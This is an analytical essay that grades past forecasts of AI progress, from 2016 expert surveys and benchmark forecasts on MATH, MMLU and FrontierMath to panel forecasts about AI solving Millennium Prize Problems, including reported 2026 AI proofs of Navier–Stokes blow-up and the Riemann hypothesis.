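A panel of this kind starts with a question that has a deadline and a rule for settling it, such as how high any program will score on a named test by 30 June 2023. The organisers recruit forecasters, record their backgrounds and ask each of them for probabilities. For a test score, each forecaster spreads the probability over the possible results, such as a 50% chance of more than 60 and a 5% chance of more than 80. For an event, the organisers ask either how likely it is by a given year or by which years its chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

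The organisers pool the forecasters' answers, often by taking the median. After the deadline, a judge resolves the question by deciding what happened, and the organisers calculate a Brier or log score for each person or group.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a large early survey of machine learning researchers. In May and June 2016, the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML, two leading conferences in the field, and 352 replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Each respondent saw a random selection, so each milestone received between 24 and 52 responses.

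These respondents built machine learning systems, but seldom the kind they were asked about, so they were close to outsiders on many of the milestones. Someone who worked on image recognition, for example, might have to predict when a robot would outrun the fastest humans over five kilometres.

Their answers varied widely. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a later survey, the 26 people who forecast human-level translation in 2016 put an even chance of it between 2 and 40 years away, with a median of 7. Grace and colleagues pooled the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. In the pooled forecasts, 20 of the 32 milestones had an even chance of arriving within ten years.

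The wording of a question also affected the answers. Respondents gave a median of ten years when asked how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of composing a US top-40 song. But they gave a median of only 27.5% when asked how likely this was to happen within ten years. A consistent group would have said 50%. Many of them had probably never thought about the question and were making up an answer.

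Levermore (2023) scored the survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, using the median years that respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. The survey had asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. Levermore therefore allowed an extra year, comparing the number of milestones that respondents expected to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey with the number that AI had publicly reached by February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, while the experts had expected about nine.

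The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Levermore also calculated the score with every forecast date moved later or earlier, and with the dates assigned to the milestones at random.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.19 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 or 0.27 |
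| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

(His text is inconsistent about which of the two 1.5 figures is which.) He concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate and would have done worse if they had been either more or less optimistic.

How good 0.19 is depends on the comparison. Putting 50% on every milestone scores 0.25, and choosing probabilities at random scores about 0.33. The experts beat both, but 22 of the milestones had not happened, so a forecaster could do well just by giving all of them a low probability. Suppose someone foresaw that about nine would happen, had no idea which, and gave each a chance of 9/32, or 28%. The score would be

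(10/32)(1 − 0.28)² + (22/32)(0.28)² = 0.22

The experts' knowledge of the order of the milestones improved their score only from 0.22 to 0.19. Most of their success came from judging the overall pace.

The penalty for moving the dates may also be partly due to round numbers. When the cut-off fell between two of a milestone's dates, Levermore used the probability for the earlier one. If a milestone had a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10, he counted it as 10% at the cut-off of five and a half years, although a straight line between the points gives 24%. He notes that most milestones had one of their three dates at five years. Multiplying 5 by 1.2 gives 6, which moves that date past the cut-off and lowers the recorded probability. That would explain why moving the dates slightly later did much more harm than moving them slightly sooner.

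In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in June 2023, Alexander graded the same survey by comparing the experts' median dates with events. He counted six milestones that they had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of Angry Birds. He was most impressed by the forecast that AI would write good high-school essays in 2023, the year it began to do so. But that date depends on the question's wording. Grace and colleagues averaged the survey's two wordings and got 2026.

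He then looked at the 2022 survey, in which Katja Grace put the same questions to a new set of researchers from the same conferences and 740 replied. This time nine milestones came sooner than expected and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey closed. The researchers' median forecasts for those five were four to ten years, 16 to 40 times as long as the actual wait. Some milestones had been reached before the survey. The researchers expected a program capable of winning the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019.

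Alexander suggests that people who have no model of a problem guess a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year of the survey. They put easy things about three years away, harder ones five to ten, and very hard ones fifty. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between not moving at all and moving the full six years, as it would if people always guessed the same wait. If he is right, the 2016 group looked accurate because six or seven years happened to be about the right wait for many tasks. The 2022 results are hard to explain otherwise, since respondents who followed the tasks closely would have known about the poker program.

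Both gradings also stop in 2023, so neither includes the 2016 respondents' forecast that AI would not routinely prove publishable theorems for another 43 years. By 2026, AI was solving long-open problems, and that forecast looked decades too late.

### Steinhardt's forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, tried a narrower approach. He chose four existing tests and paid for forecasts of the best score any program would have on each by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, which pays its users for accurate forecasts. The two most important tests were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two measured recognition of actions in video and of pictures altered to fool the program.

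| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. In August 2021, when the best program scored 6.9% on MATH, the forecasters expected a score of 52% in June 2025. A program reached about that score in ten and a half months instead of 46, so the forecast wait was about 4.4 times the actual one. Steinhardt had already been surprised by how much progress they forecast by 2025.

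Google released Minerva, the model that set the record score, on the day the question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have looked far more accurate, even though the forecasters would have had the same information.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply not tried hard. Between 60 and 70 people shared the prizes, about $20 each per question, and Hypermind's form limited how wide a range they could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its forecast for 2026 put the chance of a score above 50% at only about one in four. He had no formal forecasts from machine-learning researchers, but from conversations he thought they had expected even less.

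In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts of the best scores language models would reach on MATH and MMLU by June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both near the middle of the ranges he had given. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares his forecasts with others' and ranks Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' forecasts, slightly ahead of him. After him came the AI experts from the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, then that tournament's superforecasters, and then Hypermind. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%. Steinhardt said at the time that this was too low, because combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

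His own method was to list what might raise the score and estimate how much each item would add. For MATH the list included:

- taking the commonest of many answers to the same question;
- training on more mathematics;
- prompting a model to reason in steps;
- building larger models.

He could easily imagine a gain of 14 points from these. The score rose by 19. His estimate had left out that larger models usually also learn from more data. His final forecast, which also drew on past trends, was slightly too high. Hsu had reasoned in much the same way about Go, and in both cases an insider who asked how progress might happen did better than people who judged how hard the task looked.

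The ranking rests on only two tests. The tournament had asked for scores in 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not check its forecasts against results in 2023. He used the current Metaculus forecast for 2024 instead, which gave the MMLU score an even chance of ending above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance of ending above the experts'. That is a reasonable substitute, but Metaculus was itself one of the forecasters being ranked. The actual results later put the experts and superforecasters in the same order.

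Metaculus has a larger but less impressive record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple base-rate formula on both AI and other questions, but by a smaller margin on AI. Its users also underestimated how soon AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students. After Minerva, they cut their expected wait from ten years to seven, but AI reached that standard in three.

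In 2022 Steinhardt thought experts were worse forecasters than generalists, but in 2023 the experts did very well. He attributed the difference partly to effort, because in 2022 he had been thinking of casual remarks, whereas the 2023 forecasts were written probabilities with a small reward for being right. He suggested giving expert forecasts more weight when experts make them formally. Sarma and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, but the formal forecasts that failed so badly in 2022 were Hypermind's.

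Some of the best-informed people did not take part. In a comment on the 2023 review, a forecaster who had entered both Hypermind's contest and the tournament said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months. Another reader replied that people with early access have a duty not to reveal what they know. Forecasts from a panel that follows this rule show what people could work out from public information, but little about how well laboratory staff could have forecast.

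### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were divided about equally between superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or long-term risk in general. They answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, explained their reasoning and argued with one another. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much.

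By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about what AI could do. Three were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems performed at gold level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

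| Outcome | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1. That ratio greatly overstates the evidence in the experts' favor, because the outcomes weren't independent and all resulted from the same few years of fast progress in language models. The experts also forecast poorly, giving the Olympiad result less than one chance in ten.

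Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The experts did better on AI, but larger errors on climate questions helped offset that lead. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

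In all of these cases the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate where change was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect change as much as knowledge of AI. The four AI questions can't distinguish these explanations because progress was fast on all of them.

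In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva result, which appeared about when the first forecasts were due, and that experts were more likely to have heard of it. If so, part of the experts' advantage was knowing about a recent result, which outsiders could quickly learn once someone pointed it out. The superforecasters later raised their numbers, and one participant cited Steinhardt's 2022 figures as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

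The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. There were also few AI specialists, and only nine of them answered a separate tournament question on the date of advanced AI, compared with more than 30 superforecasters. The apparent difference between the two professions could reflect the opinions of a handful of people.

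Members of the public did far worse than either group. The institute gave the questions to a sample of educated people, who typically scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Yet individual participants, both experts and superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

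The result covers all 38 questions, most of which were about things that change less abruptly than AI, so it doesn't show that the rules would have forecast AI well. A no-change rule would have badly missed the rise in MATH scores from 6.9% to 50.3% in under a year.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, opened a survey on where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers with the organisers. Most of the 421 forecasters found the survey through the website's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The forecasters were therefore mainly junior insiders who already believed progress would be fast.

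| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
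| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five tests, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. Epoch AI found two mistakes in the reasons people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some judged the test hard and did not extrapolate the trend in its scores. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would draw scrutiny, which was sensible insider reasoning but made the forecast worse.

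The accuracy of the 40% median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because the median combined out-of-date forecasts with ones that overreacted to news. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored about 24%, up from 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, an earlier review, notes that o3 had already passed the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, people who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those who answered after it were about 10 points too high.

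The survey also asked for 80% ranges, which should contain the result about 80% of the time. On the five tests, 70% to 87% of the ranges did, so these forecasters had a fair idea of how uncertain they were. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. The survey gave an outdated starting figure for the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but Epoch AI estimates that even a corrected figure and the fastest growth that many respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

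Optimism about AI in general made no clear difference to accuracy. People who expected AI to match humans at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse on the tests than those who expected it later, but the gap was too small to draw a conclusion from.

Three questions concerned the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three rose, for a Brier score of

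(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

which is no better than saying 50% each time. The weapons question went worst because many respondents did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. Her forecast for the following year held for seven weeks. She was predicting the record time horizon, a measure from METR, the AI-testing organisation where she now works. An AI agent has a time horizon of five hours if it succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert five hours. The record in January 2026 was roughly five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate would reach just under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace continued, and gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20%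 chance of more than 40.

In February METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra's forecast had put that level in July. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast on 5 March and guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Her old forecast, a rise from 5 hours to 24, required 2.3 doublings, while a rise to 100 requires 4.3, so she had nearly doubled her estimate of the year's progress based on one model.

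METR's 95% range for that one measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra gave more weight to the solved tasks, and to AI agents that had written whole programs, such as a compiler, that would take people weeks or months. She also doubted that METR could make enough long tasks to measure the best agents by December. If she is right, faster progress in AI will make forecasts about it harder to settle.

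Todd made the broadest recent comparison in October 2026. He had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own answers with those of its experts, superforecasters and members of the public. On most measures, the results had already exceeded these forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
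| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average in every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

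Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also read test scores on the wrong scale. When a test is new, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as closer to a rise from 10% to 12%.

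Company leaders were the only group Todd found mostly too early. His rule of thumb is that what they said would take six months took between six and 18, a wait ratio (predicted wait divided by actual wait) between 0.33 and 1. That error is small in months, but at the low end it is proportionally nearly as large as Herbert Simon's about chess. Forecasts that were too slow missed by a larger factor. In August 2025 Todd expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but a score of 94% came after 13 months instead of about 64, a ratio close to 5.

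Todd's finding that AI experts came closer than superforecasters agrees with the tournament's results on AI, but his method makes it weak evidence. He compares single numbers with results without a common scoring rule, so a group that gave a wide, cautious range gets no credit for it. He also grades his own forecasts, and marks some as on track because their deadlines have not arrived. Company leaders make most of their predictions in interviews and essays, and these loosely worded claims are easier to judge generously than a predicted test score.

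Another problem is that forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong sooner than those that are too high. A record score can only go up, so a result in April can exceed a forecast for December 2026, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. A comparison made in October can therefore include only the errors from forecasts that were too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which he suspects is too high, could not yet be judged when he wrote.

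That bias cannot explain the misses on FrontierMath or the programming contests, where the forecasts were already wrong by a factor of two or more, months before the deadline. But both the bias and the choice of forecasters make the overall picture look more lopsided than it may turn out to be. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public predictions about that year, found that most of them had overestimated AI. It warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from AI, whereas the panel's members answered because they were asked. Many of the panel's forecasts for 2026 fall due on 31 December, when the ones that were too high will also count.

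## Research mathematics: forecasts about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

Benchmarks such as FrontierMath use problems with known answers. In August 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members about unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had announced seven of these problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. The other six were still open when the panel answered. AI solved one of them about a year later and another in November 2026.

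### What AI proved in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September an internal OpenAI system proved that it can blow up. OpenAI released the proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), along with a computer-checkable version. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as specialists in the subject, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), which puts the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more.

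In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. This settles the problem as the institute posed it, because the official statement allows such a force in the two alternatives where the flow breaks down. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists these as the two that OpenAI addressed. Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved a stronger result in November with heavy help from AI. They showed that a fluid can blow up without any outside force.

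On 20 November Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

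Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed four things, which the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
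- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, although nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. AI has also made progress on a third problem, Yang–Mills. An OpenAI system constructed a quantum theory of the kind the problem requires, but the second half, a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", is still open.

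### The panel's answer and the pace of ordinary mathematics

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same figures. The panel, which included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, and 1,022 members of the public answered the same question.

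A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in mid-2038, nearly 13 years after the survey. OpenAI published its proof after one year, so the wait ratio is about 12.5. The experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Many of the low forecasters argued from the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At a steady rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one more within t years is

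1 − e^(−t/25)

The table compares this with what the experts said.

| Deadline | Years after the survey | One solution per 25 years | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 2.3 | 9% | 10% |
| End of 2030 | 5.3 | 19% | 20% |
| End of 2040 | 15.3 | 46% | 60% |

The close match at the two nearer dates may be a coincidence, and one solution is very little to base a rate on. Still, the median expert's forecasts for those dates were about the same as those of someone who expected mathematics to continue at its old pace, with AI playing an important part in any new solutions. Only the 2040 forecast leaves much room for AI to speed up progress.

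Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, uses a longer history in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He points out that the problems predate 2000 and had been around for about 100 years on average, which makes one solution in about 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the chance of another solution would be 2% by the end of 2027 and about 12% by 2040.

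Counting those earlier years is a mistake, however, because the institute picked only problems that were still open in 2000. None of them could have been solved before then, no matter how quickly mathematicians were solving hard problems in general. Long survival is some evidence that a problem is difficult, but most of those 700 years don't help in estimating the rate at which such problems are solved. Mayland gave the base rate little weight in the end.

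### New concepts, and the evidence from Olympiads

The other main argument for a low forecast was that a Millennium problem needs "deep conceptual breakthroughs", whereas AI could only recombine known techniques. One specialist accepted that current systems could get new results this way, but only results that a leading mathematician would find very easy. Several forecasters thought that AI would need an entirely new architecture.

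The 2026 proofs leave it unclear whether the problems required new concepts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio has said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (reported by Quanta Magazine and cited in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which suggests that it recombines existing ideas on an enormous scale. Other mathematicians expect to find new ideas in it, and working through the code will take years. The forecast was wrong in either case, because either AI can produce new concepts or the problem did not require them.

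Forecasters on the high side pointed to AI's gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and its rising scores on FrontierMath. A mathematician on the low side replied that an Olympiad problem takes gifted teenagers an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI was solving fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. These objections fairly described the gap in 2025 but didn't show how quickly it would close, and the panel generally underestimated the pace. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%, but AI had reached 94% by the month of the Navier–Stokes proof.

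The high forecasters' argument that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be verified has held up well. A low forecaster had worried that nobody could train a model to surpass experts, since training needs problems with a clear signal of success. Proof checkers supply that signal, even for theorems that no person has proved. Nobody outside the companies knows how much proof checkers contributed to the 2026 results, but all of the Millennium results came with Lean code.

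### What counts as solved

Some low forecasts were about the prize and not the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions for an award:

- A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
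- The solution answers the questions in the official description.

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities concluded that the two-year wait made a prize by 2027, or even 2030, almost impossible, whatever AI could do. The institute did not award Perelman's prize until 2010, more than seven years after his first paper. Mayland gave 2027 a 2% chance, reasoning that someone would have to publish a solution before the end of 2025 and the institute would then have to approve it as soon as the two years were up.

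However, the panel's resolution rule does not mention the prize. The question resolves to yes if the institute credibly reports that a solution "has been found" by AI, or by people who testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, the help counts as substantial if a majority of five mathematicians who specialise in the field agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced the solution without it. If there are no credible reports, the question resolves to no.

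The median expert can't have applied the prize rules strictly, since 10% would be far too high a chance of a publication within four months followed by instant approval. Mayland apparently did, which makes his later forecasts of 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 more impressive. On his reading, a solution had to be published by the end of 2028 to count by 2030, so he was giving about a 40% chance to publication within three and a half years, much more than most of the panel did.

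The outcome of the 2027 question is still uncertain. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation process as deliberately unhurried. On 4 December the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said that reaching the required human understanding would be arduous. A plain reading of the panel's rule suggests that one or two more statements like these would be enough for a yes. If the organisers wait for the prize, the answer for 2027 must be no, because two years from September 2026 falls after 2027.

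The scores depend heavily on which reading of the question the organisers choose. If the answer is yes, the median expert's 10% earns a Brier score of 0.81 and Mayland's 2% earns 0.96. If it is no, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0004, and the most sceptical forecasters will look best even though AI had solved two of the problems that year. Anyone who later uses these scores to judge who understood AI will need to check which reading the organisers chose.

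### Bridson, Hassabis and the Metaculus crowd

Forecasters on each side of the panel could cite a prominent insider. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said his company was working with a team of mathematicians and was "close to solving" one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press coverage later in 2025 suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. In June 2025 Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said AI was still "very far away" from contributing anything serious to any of the problems.

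Bridson is a mathematician, and so a task specialist, who had followed these problems as closely as anyone. His remark may well have been right as a description of AI in June 2025, but like Piet Hut's argument about Go, it inferred a long wait from a large gap. The gap Bridson described closed in 15 months. He gave no date, but if "very far" meant at least ten years, his wait ratio is 8 or more.

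Metaculus users were somewhere between the two. isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) had 230 forecasters, who put the chance at 38% in November 2025. A smaller group of 61 expected somebody to solve the next problem in September 2031. If the two answers are independent, they imply about a 19% chance that AI would solve one by then, close to the panel's 20% for the end of 2030. The two crowds had different members and incentives but made similar forecasts, and both expected much slower progress than occurred.

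Metaculus did worst on individual problems. Its median date was December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Only 21 people had answered. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, since the AI has to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. Its median was 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. These forecasts may still turn out to be reasonable, because the proofs haven't been published in a journal.

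The table measures the forecasts against the first proof of each kind, and not against any prize.

| Forecaster | Kind of forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted date | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | laboratory staff | January 2025 | January to July 2026 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Bridson | task specialist | June 2025 | "very far away" | none |
| Panel's median expert | mixed | August–September 2025 | mid-2038 (even chance) | about 12.5 |
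| Mayland | superforecaster | 2025 | 2031 to 2033 (even chance) | 6 to 8 |
| Metaculus, next problem | mainly outsiders | November 2025 | September 2031 | 7 |
| Metaculus, Riemann hypothesis | mainly outsiders | November 2025 | December 2059 | 34 |

Mayland's row covers both his own dates, which include the institute's two-year wait, and the same dates with the two years taken off.

### Did Hassabis know, or was he just optimistic?

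Hassabis's forecast was off by between two and eight months, far closer than anybody else's. Private information probably doesn't explain why he did better than the panel, because he made his forecast 20 months ahead. People inside the AI companies did know about some results before the public, but only by weeks or perhaps months. Buckmaster held back a result in September because Lean had not yet verified it, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. Alpöge discussed the timing of his Riemann announcement with Anthropic's leaders.

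Some of what he may have known in January 2025 was public. The Clay Mathematics Institute says that breakthroughs in the surrounding field had raised hopes in recent years of settling the Navier–Stokes problem soon. Panel members who gave high forecasts also thought that the problem suited AI-assisted calculation. An informed outsider clearly had a better chance of picking it than the one in six that a random choice among the six problems would give.

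There is also a strong case that Hassabis was lucky. He was describing DeepMind's own project, but the proof came from OpenAI, whose agents did in four days what he had expected from a partnership with specialists. If he based his forecast on DeepMind's project, it came true for a different reason, as Hsu's forecast about Go did. An optimist who puts every breakthrough about 18 months away will also be right when progress is very fast. Todd found that company leaders' predictions typically took one to three times as long to come true as they had said. Hassabis's took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long, which fits that pattern without any special knowledge of fluids.

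One statement isn't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. That would take a list of laboratory staff's predictions for each of the six problems, recorded beforehand, so that the successes could be compared with the failures. The statement was still useful to outsiders. Mayland called it the biggest factor in his forecast. He treated it as a claim by an interested party and wondered whether it was hyperbole, but still forecast 40% for 2030, twice the median. He suspected that many other panelists had either not seen it or given more weight to the institute's rules.

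By the summer of 2026, attentive outsiders did not need inside information from a laboratory to see what AI could do in mathematics. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) says it became clear around the middle of May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence, almost four months before the Navier–Stokes proof.

### Which way a conjecture will turn out

Specialists also predict the answer to an open question, not only when someone will find it. The institute's rules allow the Navier–Stokes prize for a proof in either direction, so people could forecast the date without predicting the answer. Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis, and they were right, but theorists who study matrix multiplication were wrong about the answer in their field.

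A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81, since log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach for very large n. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

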